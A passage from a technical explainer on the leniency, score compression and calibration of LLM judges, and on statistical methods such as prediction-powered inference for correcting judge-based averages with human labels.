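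That is 90% agreement, but the sample had equal numbers of passes and failures, while the full set had three times as many passes as failures. Scaled to the full set, the results give about 33 wrong passes (493 × 2/30) and 133 correct failures (154 × 26/30). The agent therefore passed roughly 20% of the broken functions (33 of 166). The same method gives an estimate of only 4% for working functions it rejected. Because the 20% comes from only two wrong passes in the sample, the true figure could be from about 6% to 44%.

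Leniency can also depend on the kind of test. In *EvoWeb*, people scored 300 tests that a browser agent had judged, without seeing its verdicts. Partial success counted as half a point. On 100 functional tests, the agent's average was 0.770 and the human average was 0.775. On 100 integration tests, which check whether parts of an application work together, the agent again averaged 0.770, but people averaged only 0.720.

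Judges can miss that a task is unfinished even when they see a record of the work. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on records of agents using computers, a broader set of tasks than webpages. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an incomplete task, which made up two thirds of all errors.

Letting the judge inspect the result can help. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), which also goes beyond webpages, two models judged seven groups of tasks with and without being able to inspect the environment. Inspection raised precision in 13 of the 14 comparisons and recall in 12. A stricter judge normally has higher precision but lower recall, because it rejects more good work, so a rise in both suggests that these judges had better evidence and were not merely harsher.

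### Inflated scores without a checklist

When Dai and colleagues took the checklist away from their three judges, the scores rose and clustered in a narrow band, even though the pages varied widely in quality. The models' ranking also no longer matched the one from the checklist.

A judge that gives a single overall score has no set definition of a 60. With a checklist, the score is the percentage of checks the page passes, so a page that passes 11% scores 11 however favourable the judge's general impression. The reference page in this test passes every check, which also fixes the top of the scale.

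The study can't show that the checklist scores are at the right level, because the designers in it chose between pages rather than scoring them, so "inflated" here means higher than the checklist scores. There is better evidence that the checklist helped the judges tell pages apart, because it also raised their agreement with the designers.

### Intervals around scores

A model's score of 4 out of 5 doesn't show how far a person's score might differ. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) put intervals around the scores of vision-language model (VLM) judges to show this uncertainty. They used 5,717 answers from the 2024 study *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, all to questions about images and each with a 1-to-5 score from one person.

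Their method, conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. The judge scores an answer, and the researchers record the probability it gave to each of the digits 1 to 5.
2. On half of the answers, a small neural network learns to predict the human score from those five probabilities.
3. The researchers choose a margin wide enough to include 90% of the human scores in that half.
4. They apply the margin to the other half and count how many human scores fall inside.

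In the simplest version, the interval is the prediction plus or minus a fixed margin. If 90% of the predictions are within 1.5 points of the human score, a prediction of 3 gets an interval from 1.5 to 4.5. Kumar and colleagues mainly used a more flexible version whose width varies from answer to answer. These are the results for LLaVA-Critic-7B, a small model trained as a judge.

| Material | Average width, out of 4 points | Correlation with human scores |
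|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic quality of images | 2.08 | 0.40 |
| Images with encyclopedia text | 2.38 | 0.16 |
| Web-based queries | 2.69 | 0.27 |
| Charts | 3.08 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics with images | 3.37 | 0.38 |
| Infographics | 3.50 | 0.41 |

The widths run from 52% to 88% of the four-point distance between the lowest score, 1, and the highest, 5. The paper's abstract gives about 40% and 70% because those figures are the widths divided by five, the number of possible scores.

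Across all the material, the intervals averaged 3.05 points wide, which is hardly better than having no judge. People gave only 11% of the answers a 1, so an interval from 2 to 5 for every answer would be three points wide and contain 89% of the human scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash's intervals were slightly narrower, averaging 2.85 points.

The 90% guarantee also holds only on average. LLaVA-Critic's intervals contained 98% of the human scores of 4 but only 53% of the human scores of 1. The intervals were least reliable for the worst answers, which the judge tended to overrate.

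### What the title claim rests on

The claim that judges "can rank but cannot score" comes from comparing the last two columns of the table. Charts had the highest correlation of all 14 kinds of material, but their intervals covered more than three quarters of the scale. Encyclopedia images had a low correlation but fairly narrow intervals.

"Can rank" overstates the judges' ability. By the bell-curve formula given earlier, a judge with a correlation of 0.51 orders about 67% of pairs the same way people do. The three judges' overall correlations, from 0.30 to 0.46, correspond to 60% to 65% of pairs. These rankings come from separate scores, and Kumar and colleagues did not test whether the judges do better when they compare two answers directly.

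The width of an interval also depends on how much the human scores vary. If people gave nearly every answer a 4, even a useless judge would have narrow intervals, along with a low correlation. This could explain some of the difference between charts and encyclopedia images.

Model judges can score accurately on some tasks. On a set of image captions with scores averaged over several people, LLaVA-Critic had a correlation of 0.91 with those scores, and its average interval was only 0.68 points wide. The task was clearer and the human scores were less noisy, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more. Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, a larger model with no special training as a judge, had a correlation of only 0.13 on a sample of these captions.

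### Telling bunched scores from noisy ones

All three judges overrated the answers that people scored lowest and underrated those that people scored highest. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as compression towards the middle of the scale. The last column here, calculated from their published tables, suggests that only one judge compressed its scores in this way. People gave a 1 or a 5 to 34% of the answers.

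| Judge | Average error | Error where people gave 1 | Error where people gave 5 | Share of its scores that were 1 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | +0.38 | +1.73 | −0.74 | 42% |
| Phi-4 | +0.08 | +1.98 | −1.04 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.05 | +0.89 | −0.87 | 62% |

Phi-4 did bunch its scores, giving a 4 to about half of the answers. Gemini used the ends of the scale much more than people did, but its errors followed the same pattern. A judge can't go below 1 or above 5, so any error on an answer at either end must be towards the middle. A builder who suspects bunching should therefore also compare the spread of the judge's scores with that of the human scores.

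### Why subtracting a constant leaves scores bunched

Subtracting two points from each of Judge F's scores makes them all correct. Judge G's average error is already zero, so the same method changes nothing. Subtracting a constant *c* never changes the gap between two scores *a* and *b*:

(*a* − *c*) − (*b* − *c*) = *a* − *b*

For example, removing Phi-4's average error of 0.08 would still leave its scores 1.90 points too high on the worst answers and 1.12 points too low on the best.

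LLM judges also compress scores when they mark essays on a longer scale. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 judges marked Brazilian exam essays out of 1,000, averaging 62 points too high on the weakest fifth and 216 too low on the strongest. Adding 77 points to every score would make both errors 139 points, but it wouldn't widen the gap between the scores of the best and worst essays. Only one of the 12 judges was more lenient than the human markers overall, so LLM judges aren't always lenient.

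Stretching the scale can restore the gaps. For Judge G, the formula is:

corrected score = 5 + 3 × (score − 5)

Stretching the scores turns 4, 5 and 6 into 2, 5 and 8. It also triples any random error, so an error of half a point becomes a point and a half. If the judge had given all three shops a 5, there would be no differences to stretch. Neither method helps with Judge H, whose only wrong score is for the shop with the broken checkout.

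Adjusting a model's scores to match human ratings can remove its average error but leave much of the disagreement. *AUV-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the appearance of user interfaces and found its ratings about 0.81 points higher than designers' on average. It then fitted a separate adjustment for each of eight qualities, using 1,395 interfaces that designers had rated, which reduced the average bias to about zero. For text quality, the bias fell from 0.84 to zero, but the typical distance from the designers' ratings fell only from 1.05 to 0.69.

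### A cautious instruction

Telling a judge to be harsher takes much less work. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played visitors to ten British bank and fashion websites and suggested improvements, such as showing numeric clothing sizes next to letters. GPT-5.4 decided whether each suggestion would make a real difference to that visitor. Three experts judged 43 of the suggestions, and comparing GPT-5.4's verdicts with theirs gave the 43% false positive rate mentioned earlier.

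The researchers then told the judge to "BE VERY HARSH" and reject a suggestion unless three human annotators would all accept it. Kappa with the majority of the experts rose from 0.40 to 0.48. If chance agreement was near 50%, this gain amounts to about two more correct verdicts out of 43. The researchers don't report the new false positive rate, so it is unclear how much the instruction reduced the judge's leniency.

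The experts' kappa of 0.72 is a high standard because they reached it only after debating their disagreements. When they worked independently, it was 0.38. Comparing GPT-5.4's kappa of 0.48 with 0.72 may therefore understate how close the model is to an expert working alone.

Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, whose kappa was 0.59, also raised the share of suggestions that the judge accepted.

| Basis for the suggestions | Accepted by GPT-5.4 | Accepted by GPT-5.5 |
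|---|---|---|
| Homepage code only | 14% | 27% |
| Simulated visits without images | 24% | 40% |
| Simulated visits with images | 45% | 64% |

Both judges produce the same order, but their acceptance rates differ by 13 to 19 points. The judge that agreed better with the experts was also more lenient, so the harsh instruction may have made GPT-5.4 too strict. This is uncertain because there were only 43 labelled suggestions.

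### Comparing the remedies

The entries in this table are judgments based on the evidence in this section, most of which comes from material other than webpages.

| Remedy | Scores too high overall | Bunched scores | Broken features passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Lowers them | Spreads them out | Helps little if the judge can't test the feature |
| Cautious instruction | Lowers them by an unpredictable amount | Probably no effect | Fewer, but the judge may reject more working features |
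| Examples scored by people | Depends on the mix of examples | Might help | Helps little if the judge can't test the feature |
| Running the page | Lowers them if hidden faults were the cause | Helps only if hidden faults were the cause | Fewer, if the agent can operate the page |

For webpages, it makes sense to combine a checklist with a live browser, because the checklist defines the scale and the browser supplies evidence for each item. Changing the prompt is easier, but the effect depends more on the judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 designs for judging text answers and found that longer, more detailed prompts almost always made judges stricter. Its measure of leniency fell from 81% with the basic prompt to 52% with one of the longest. On borderline answers, however, leniency was 0% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, although overall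 accuracy differed little between judges. An instruction that corrects Gemini's leniency could therefore make GPT-5.5 reject even more good answers.

Examples in the prompt can show a judge what deserves a low score. *PosterGen* (2025) uses them to counter generous scores for academic posters, illustrating scores of 1 to 3 with common flaws and scores of 4 and 5 with strengths. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that the balance of examples affected how many answers to questions about videos a judge accepted. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of answers in one collection and 83% in another, 29.5 and 19.5 points more than people did. When most were rejections, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate. People who choose examples for a judge should therefore include at least as many failures as successes.

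Adding more judges does not reliably correct leniency. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that judges tend to recognise correct answers but accept too many wrong ones, and that ordinary voting doesn't fix this because the judges share the same tendency. Letting a minority of judges veto a pass worked better, though it can't catch a fault that every judge misses.

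## The statistics of correcting a judge with human labels

A team can also leave a biased judge as it is and use a human-labelled sample to correct the average that it reports.

In this invented example, a model writes 2,200 webpages and a judge passes or fails each one. The team picks 200 pages at random for people to label as good or bad. On the other 2,000, the judge passes 79%. The labelled pages look like this:

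| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People call the page good | 133 | 7 | 140 |
| People call the page bad | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| **Total** | **157** | **43** | **200** |

People passed 70% of these pages and the judge passed 78.5%, so the 79% is probably too high. The usual 95% interval for 2,000 pages, from 77% to 81%, doesn't allow for this bias.

### Correcting with error rates

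The judge passes some pages that are good and some that it mistakes for good. Its sensitivity is 133/140, or 95%. Its specificity is 36/60, or 60%, so it passes 40% of the bad pages. If *t* is the true pass rate, then:

judge's pass rate = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *t* gives the correction:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

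= (0.79 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.39 / 0.55 = 70.9%

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's pass rate and its error rates.

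The first equation also shows how a judge distorts comparisons between models. With these error rates, the judge's pass rate is 0.40 + 0.55*t*, so a true gap of ten points between two models shrinks to 5.5. The judge overstates true pass rates below about 89% and understates those above it. The error-rate formula restores the ten-point gap, while subtracting the same constant from both models' pass rates leaves it at 5.5.

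Lee and colleagues extend the method to rating scales by estimating how often the judge gives each score to pages that people scored 1, 2, 3 and so on. They tested this on simulated reviews with six grades, using a judge that avoided the extremes. People would have given 250 of 1,000 items a "weak accept". The judge gave that grade to 312 on average, and the correction reduced this to 265. However, a scale with more grades has more error rates to estimate, and each grade needs enough human labels. If people rarely give a score of 1 out of 5, a team may have to merge the lowest grades.

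### Why the formula can become unstable

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which magnifies any error in the numerator. If the two rates sum to exactly 1, the judge passes the same share of good pages as of bad ones. Its verdicts then contain no information about quality, and the formula divides by zero.

When sensitivity and specificity add up to just above 1, the formula's answer isn't useful. If both are 60%, for example, the divisor is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the judge's pass rate becomes an error of five points in the result. The formula can also produce impossible answers. If a judge with the original error rates passed only 38% of pages, the estimated true pass rate would be −4%.

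The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth because of luck in sampling. Lee and colleagues give its square, the variance, as:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*b* + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*g*] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *p* is the judge's pass rate on *N* unlabelled pages, *s* is its sensitivity, *c* is its specificity, and *g* and *b* are the numbers of pages that people labelled good and bad. In the example, the standard error is about 4.4 points. If the team ignored the judge and reported that people passed 70% of 200 pages, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points. The correction removes the judge's bias, but the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

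The correction formula improves on human labels alone only if the judge is quite accurate. Lee and colleagues derive the threshold for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, assuming a large labelled sample and unlimited judge verdicts. Both rates must exceed about 85%. When both are 90%, the formula is better only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. GPT-4.1 had a sensitivity of 90% on webpage functions, but a specificity of only 57%.

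A team can make the estimate somewhat more precise by choosing how many good and bad pages to label. In the example, splitting the 200 labels almost evenly between good and bad pages would reduce the standard error from 4.4 to about 4.2 points, because specificity is the less certain of the two rates. But nobody knows which pages are bad until people have labelled them, so this works best with an existing collection of labelled pages.

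### Correcting with the average difference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need the two error rates. It takes the judge's average on the unlabelled pages and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labelled ones:

corrected average = judge's average + average of (human score − judge's score)

= 79% + (70% − 78.5%) = 70.5%

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for use with any machine-learning prediction, and tried it on data from fields such as astronomy and proteomics. The method requires no assumptions about how the predictions arise, and it works directly on rating scales.

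The variance has two parts, one for each sample:

variance = variance of judge's scores / *N* + variance of (human − judge) / *n*

In the example, the number of human labels, *n*, is 200. The human label minus the judge's is 0 on 169 pages, −1 on the 24 bad pages that the judge passed and +1 on the seven good pages that it failed. This difference has a variance of 0.148, so the standard error is √(0.166/2,000 + 0.148/200), or 2.9 points. Nearly all of that error comes from the 200 labelled pages, so running the judge on another 20,000 pages would barely reduce it.

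### Giving the judge less weight

The same calculation can start from the human average:

corrected average = human average + *w* × (judge's average on unlabelled pages − judge's average on labelled pages)

A weight *w* of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) introduced a method that automatically picks the weight to make the estimate as precise as possible.

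Written this way, the formula uses the judge to estimate whether the labelled pages happened to be better or worse than average. The judge passed 78.5% of the labelled pages and 79% of the rest, so the labelled pages were probably slightly worse than average, and the 70% pass rate from human labels should rise a little.

It should rise by less than the full half point because the judge's verdicts are unreliable. Of the pages the judge passed, 84.7% were good. Of those it failed, 16.3% were good. An extra pass is therefore worth only 0.684 of an extra good page. The best weight is slightly lower still, because the judge's average on the unlabelled pages is itself uncertain:

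*w* = (0.847 − 0.163) × 2,000/2,200 = 0.62

The corrected average is 70% + 0.62 × 0.5%, or 70.3%, with a standard error of 2.6 points.

Effective sample size makes the methods easier to compare. It is the number of human labels needed to get the same precision without the judge. The last two columns show the same calculation for a much weaker judge, with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity.

| Method | Standard error, original judge | Effective labels | Standard error, weak judge | Effective labels |
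|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.2 | 200 | 3.2 | 200 |
| Error-rate formula | 4.4 | 107 | 18.2 | 6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.9 | 255 | 4.5 | 105 |
| Weighted form | 2.6 | 304 | 3.2 | 206 |

With the original judge, the weighted form of prediction-powered inference makes 200 human labels as informative as 304 labels without a judge. With the weak judge, the ordinary form does worse than using the human labels alone, while the weighted form gives the judge little weight and does no worse than the labels alone.

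Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this order holds beyond the example. If people label a random sample and the samples are large, ordinary prediction-powered inference is more precise than the error-rate formula for any judge that is better than chance but not perfect. The best-weighted form of prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as either. In their simulations with sensitivity and specificity of 60%, the error-rate formula's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the weighted form's.

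For yes-or-no verdicts, no other method in the same general class does better than the weighted form in large samples. For rating scales, another method can do better, because using one weight treats each extra point from the judge as the same change in human score. A judge's 4 and 5 might correspond to nearly equal human scores, while its 3 corresponds to a much lower one. Chen and colleagues show that replacing each judge score with the average human score for pages that received it can then give narrower intervals.

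### Random samples and stable error rates

The weighted form is better if the labelled pages are a random sample of the pages in the report, and the error-rate formula is useful when they aren't.

Suppose the team reuses its 200 labels to evaluate a new model whose true pass rate is 90%. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, the judge will pass 89.5% of the new pages. The error-rate formula adjusts this to 90%, the correct rate. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old difference of 8.5 points and gets 81%. The weighted form gets about 77%, because it starts from the human average for the old model. In simulations, Lee and colleagues also found that only the error-rate formula remained unbiased when the labelled pages had a different pass rate from the rest.

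For webpages, though, the judge's error rates may well change from one model to the next. A better model may leave out fewer elements, so a larger share of its remaining faults would be buttons that look right but do nothing. Judges that read code tend to miss such faults. If specificity fell from 60% to 40% on the new model's pages, the judge would pass 91.5% of them, and the formula would give 93.6% instead of the correct 90%. Self-preference would change the error rates too. Collecting new labels for each model is the safest solution, and it also lets the team use the more precise weighted form.

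Sending reviewers the pages that are hardest for the judge is sensible, but it conflicts with the need for random sampling. If people label only pairs on which the judge changed its verdict when the two pages were swapped, the judge will look much less accurate than it is. The team can still give difficult pages a higher chance of review, but every page needs some chance, and the team has to weight each label in inverse proportion to that chance. A label on a page with a 10% chance of selection counts five times as much as one on a page with a 50% chance.

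The labelled pages also have to be new to the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the method is valid only if the predictions don't depend on the data used for the correction. If the team tuned the judge's prompt on the 200 labelled pages, the correction will probably be too small.

All these methods also treat the human labels as correct. Suppose ten of the 140 "good" pages have a broken form that no reviewer tried. The true pass rate on the labelled pages is then 65%, but every corrected figure will still be close to 70%. The methods estimate how these reviewers would have judged all the pages, including what the reviewers would have missed. If reviewers see only screenshots, the corrected result estimates how good the pages look in screenshots.

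### Averages and single pages

None of these corrections changes the verdict on any individual page. In the example, the judge passed 1,580 of the 2,000 unlabelled pages. The labelled sample suggests that about 240 of those are bad, and that about 70 of the 420 it failed are good. The correction uses these numbers to bring the average down to about 70%, but it doesn't show which of the passed pages are bad.

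A developer deciding whether to publish a page that the judge has passed therefore knows only that it has roughly an 85% chance of being good. That figure is also an average, and the chance could be much lower for a game than for a simple home page.

The same problem arises when a judge supplies the reward for training a model. Training depends on which pages get a high reward, so a judge that overlooks broken buttons will keep rewarding pages that have them, even if the team accurately corrects the average score it reports. Fixing this requires a better judge, such as one that clicks the buttons.

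### Why a judge rarely more than doubles the value of human labels

Running the judge on more pages can't make up for a shortage of human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a ceiling for yes-or-no scores. It applies to every unbiased method that works from the scores alone, without using the content of the pages:

effective labels ≤ human labels / (1 − ρ²)

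Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is 0.376, so 200 human labels can never be worth more than 321 labels used alone, even with unlimited judge verdicts. With the 2,000 unlabelled pages, they are already worth 304.

Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's true score. In that case, the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. For webpages, the true score would be the share of the model's pages that people pass, or the share of comparisons it wins.

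This condition is easier to understand by imagining a judge that passes everything. If people pass 90% of a model's pages, that judge agrees with them 90% of the time. A real judge meets the condition if it agrees with people no more often than this. It can still be useful, depending on which mistakes it makes. Take 100 pages, of which ten are bad, and three judges that each make ten mistakes:

| Judge's mistakes | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
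|---|---|
| Catches all ten bad pages but fails ten good ones | 180 |
| Misses five bad pages and fails five good ones | 125 |
| Passes everything | 100 |

All three judges have 90% agreement, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show how many labels a judge can save. Even a judge that passed a random 90% of pages without looking at them would agree with people 82% of the time and have no bias on average, but it would add nothing to the human labels.

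The condition doesn't hold in the worked example, because the judge agrees with people on 84.5% of the labelled pages and the model's pass rate is only 70%. The judge could in principle more than double the effective number of labels, but its correlation with people is too low. It would help even less with better models. If its error rates stayed the same, it could multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1.6 at a pass rate of 70%, 1.4 at 90% and 1.25 at 95%.

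The general ceiling also applies to pairwise comparison. If two models are evenly matched and the judge errs equally often in each direction, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. GPT-4.1's 83.5% agreement with experts on the clear pairs in WebDevJudge would then make each human label worth at most 1.8 labels without the judge. Gemini 3 Flash's 69.1% agreement with Code Arena votes would make each vote worth at most 1.2 votes without the judge. The agreement rate would have to be about 85% to double the value of each vote.

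The factor of two doesn't apply to every judge. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises to four. This could happen when a strong judge evaluates a much weaker model, or when checking is much easier than doing, as when an agent only has to click to discover that a page's star rating doesn't work. Dorner and colleagues are mainly concerned with the opposite case, where a new model may be better than any available judge and people most want to know how good it is.

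### How many pages people need to review

Teams often use human labels only to show that a judge is accurate enough, and then report the judge's scores alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes treating the human ratings as the main data and the judge's as a supplement. A team would first decide how many human reviews it would need without a judge, and then calculate how many fewer it needs with one.

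Let *n*\* be the number of reviews needed without a judge, *N* the total number of pages the judge scores and *R*² the squared correlation between human and judge, estimated from a pilot study. Rearranging Kim's formula gives:

reviews needed = *n*\* × (1 − *R*²) / (1 − *R*² × *n*\*/*N*)

For a target of 200 reviews, 2,000 pages and an *R*² of 0.70, the number of reviews needed is 60 / 0.93, or 65. With only 400 pages, it is 93. However many pages the judge scores, the number can't fall below *n*\* × (1 − *R*²), which is 60 here. This restates the ceiling from Dorner and colleagues as a minimum number of reviews. If *R*² can't exceed one half, people still have to do at least half of the target number.

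An *R*² of 0.70 is optimistic for a webpage judge. With the 0.376 from the worked example, the team would need 130 reviews instead of 65. A margin of error of ±3 points would require about 900 human labels without a judge, and about 570 with this judge scoring 20,000 pages.

A pilot study that overestimates *R*² can therefore leave the team with too few reviews. If the team expects an *R*² of 0.70 and collects 65 reviews, but the true value is 0.376, those reviews will be worth only about 102 labels instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low *R*², or checking how the answer changes over a plausible range of values.

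Reviewing a larger share of the pages that the judge predicts badly can reduce the number of human reviews a little further. In one of Kim's examples, the judge scores two groups of 500 items, with an *R*² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The fewest reviews needed are 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. By the same formula, reviewing both groups at the same rate would take about 101. For webpages, the groups might be simple home pages and games. The reduction is small unless the judge is much better on one group than on the other, and the largest Kim reports is 12.9%.

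### Why people have to keep voting

Arena websites make the problem harder because they don't choose pairs of models uniformly at random. They may show new models more often, or focus on models whose ranks are uncertain, and these choices depend on earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents PP-Rank, a method that adapts the weighted correction to this situation.

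PP-Rank combines human votes with a judge's predictions on extra prompts that nobody has voted on. It weights each vote by the inverse of the chance that the website shows that pair of models. It can also weight the judge differently for each pair, so that the judge has more influence on pairs where it predicts votes well.

The error in an estimated win rate normally falls as one over the square root of the number of rounds, where each round produces one vote on some pair. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of showing a particular pair to people shrinks towards zero, no statistically well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can improve this fast, even with help from a fixed judge. Human votes are needed to measure how the judge's predictions for the pair differ from people's preferences, and too few votes leave that difference uncertain.

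Suppose a website shows a pair with a probability of 10% in every round. After a million rounds, it has 100,000 votes on that pair, and the standard error of an evenly split win rate is about 0.16 points. If the probability instead falls as one over the square root of the round number, the website has only about 2,000 votes, and the standard error is 1.1 points. The estimate still improves, but much more slowly. The proof allows improvement this slow, and it doesn't require a large share of human votes.

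It does require human preferences to be noisy, meaning that different people shown the same prompt and pair of models could choose differently. Because visitors disagree, no judge can predict every individual vote perfectly. If one could, the website could stop asking people.

Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank on text answers from ten models, using another model to simulate the human votes. With 10,000 votes and 30,000 extra prompts, it reduced the average squared error of the models' scores by 36% compared with votes alone, about as much as collecting 1.6 times as many votes would. The ordinary weighted correction ignores how the website chooses pairs. When the website concentrated on the leading models, that correction's 90% intervals for the difference in scores never contained the true value for at least one pair.

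A separate simulation measured how much a website could save by showing expensive models less often while keeping its ranking about equally precise. The saving was 53% with a judge that gave the exact probability of each preference, 14% with a judge halfway between that one and a useless one, and 0.2% with the useless one.

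## Tests of how much the corrections help

To test the corrections on real data, researchers take a collection that people have fully labelled and hide most of the labels. They use the rest to correct the judge, compare the result with the average of all the human labels, and repeat this with many different samples. They measure the error left after correction and the coverage, which is the share of repeats in which the confidence interval contains the average of all the human labels. A sound 95% interval should have coverage of about 95%.

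The trials below use chatbot answers, translations, exam questions and code rather than webpages, so their percentages may not apply to webpages even where the reasons behind them do.

### Win rates from fewer than 50 votes

Chen and colleagues, who proved how the corrections rank by precision, also tested them on votes from Chatbot Arena. They compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, using 414 to 494 votes for each pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same answers. The test was repeated 1,000 times, and each time the corrections could use a random 10% of a pair's votes (41 to 49 votes). The confidence intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

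| Method | Coverage | Average width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0% to nearly 100% | Not given |
| Error-rate formula | 100% | 76 to 96 |
| Prediction-powered inference | Slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 |
| Weighted form | About 90% | 27 to 30 |

In three of the six combinations of judge and rival, the interval based on the judge alone never contained the true win rate. When GPT-5.2 judged the contests against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interval nearly always contained it, because the judge's errors happened to cancel out. Nobody could have told these cases apart without human votes. The error-rate formula's intervals always contained the true win rate, but only because they were so wide that they excluded almost nothing.

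The weighted form did best, but it wasn't compared with the simplest alternative, averaging the human votes without a judge. An ordinary 90% interval from 41 votes is at most 26 points wide, and the weighted form's intervals were no narrower. The judges were too inaccurate to add much, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to between 1.14 and 1.46 (1 means no information and 2 means perfect accuracy). If the two models are evenly matched, the ceiling from Dorner and colleagues implies that adding a judge makes each human vote worth at most 1.02 to 1.28 votes without one. In the contests with Qwen3, where both judges scored 1.14, almost all the useful information came from the small human sample.

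### How many labels a judge saves

A small human sample also removed a large bias in translation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares pairs of translation systems from six collections from an annual competition, each with 11 to 17 systems. Each comparison used 20 to 200 sentences with human scores and another 800 with only automatic ones. The 95% intervals based on GEMBA, a prompted language model, contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The weighted correction raised this to close to 95%, with narrower intervals than human scores alone would give.

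With many unlabelled sentences, the share of labels saved is about the square of a correlation, as in the ceiling from Dorner and colleagues. Here the correlation is between the difference in human scores and the difference in judge scores for two systems translating the same sentence. Even a judge that consistently prefers the worse translation can save labels, because the correlation is squared and the correction gives that judge's scores a negative weight.

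A typical metric saved few labels. Across all metrics and pairs of systems, the correlation averaged 0.17 to 0.25 in the six collections, and a correlation of 0.25 saves only about 6% of the labels. These averages include weak metrics. MetricX, a model trained to score translations, narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU, an older measure based on word overlap. The metrics correlated better with the scores of one system at a time, at 0.27 to 0.43. They probably distinguished easy sentences from hard ones better than they distinguished one system from another.

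Having people score both systems on the same sentences often saved more labels than using an average metric did. With human scores alone, using different sentences for each system raised the variance by 16% to 181%, so a team would need that many more labels for the same precision. The increase was 11% to 167% when the correction also used a metric.

Even with the weighted form, the usual significance test can be unreliable on very small samples. In simulations with occasional extreme scores, Gao and colleagues found that it reported a difference more than 5% of the time when there was none. A permutation test, which reverses the signs of the differences at random to see what chance alone would produce, was more reliable.

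### When a poor judge wastes labels

In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) measured how much precision a correction gains or loses when the judge is Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model judged whether text answers were helpful in one task and chose between two answers to a coding request in the other. People labelled about 10% of the items in each evaluation. The table shows how much the judge changed the effective number of labels, before and after three methods of adjusting it to human ratings.

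| Judge | Helpfulness | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | +2% | −40% |
| Output adjusted with NAPHA | +16% | +9% |
| Output adjusted with Dirichlet calibration | +21% | +26% |
| Internal steering | +38% | +39% |

On the code task, combining 200 human labels with the unadjusted judge gave results only as precise as 120 human labels used alone. The intervals still had about 95% coverage, so the results were unbiased.

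As with prediction-powered inference, precision depends on how far the human labels differ from the judge's predictions. A judge that gave every item the same score would have left the effective number of labels about the same, as long as the method weighted that score correctly. The unadjusted judge did worse because its predictions varied widely without matching people's choices closely enough.

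The weighted form in the previous section should avoid most of this loss, because it can give a useless judge zero weight, which leaves the plain human average. The method in this trial can't produce that average, even without the judge's scores. It gives each item an independent 10% chance of being labelled, so its estimate also varies with the number of items chosen. This probably explains part of the 40% loss.

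The first two adjustments change only the judge's stated probabilities. If the judge gives a 95% chance to answers that people prefer 60% of the time, they replace 95% with something near 60%. Steering uses a small trained component that reads the judge's internal state, predicts a correction and adds it at one layer, while the judge's own parameters stay fixed. It can therefore use information about an item that is present in the internal state but not in the judge's original answer.

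These gains overstate the overall savings, because the 10% excludes the human ratings used to train the adjustments and the 40% of the test items set aside for calibration. This upfront work makes most sense for a team that repeatedly evaluates the same kind of material. Steering transferred poorly between tasks. In a separate test on seven collections, the judge's average error score was 1.10 without steering, 0.47 with steering trained on the same collection and 0.85 with steering trained on another. Steering also requires access to the judge's internal state, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer for their leading models.

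### One labelled set for several models

A team comparing many models might label one model's outputs, measure the judge's error rates on them and use those rates to correct every model's score. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when the judge's error rates differ between models.

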